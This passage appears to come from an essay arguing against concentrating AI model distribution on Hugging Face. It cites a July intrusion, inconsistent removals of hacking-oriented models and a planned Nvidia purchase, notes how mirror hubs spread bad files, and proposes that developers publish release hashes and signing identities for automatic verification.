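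The July intrusion is also the best evidence against concentrating model distribution on one site, because a single break-in put millions of models at risk, including the official files of competing developers. Concentration also lets one company decide what everyone can download. In October, according to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face removed a model advertised for offensive hacking but left up others with similar descriptions, including some by the same creator. The company did not explain the difference. Nvidia's planned purchase would give a model developer control over those decisions.

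Adding more hubs might not solve the problem. Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry and Kaggle all took models from Hugging Face, so a bad file there could reach people who had never visited the site. A bad file also has to be removed from each hub separately, as the copy on Ollama showed. Separate hubs provide an independent check only if someone compares their files, and matching hashes may mean only that the hubs copied the same bad file.

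Hugging Face can keep scanning files centrally without being the only authority on who published them. Developers could list the hashes and signing identities for their releases on their own websites, and download programs could check files against those lists automatically. An intruder would then have to break into both Hugging Face and the developer's website to pass off a changed file as genuine. Volunteers could use a personal website or a code-hosting account.
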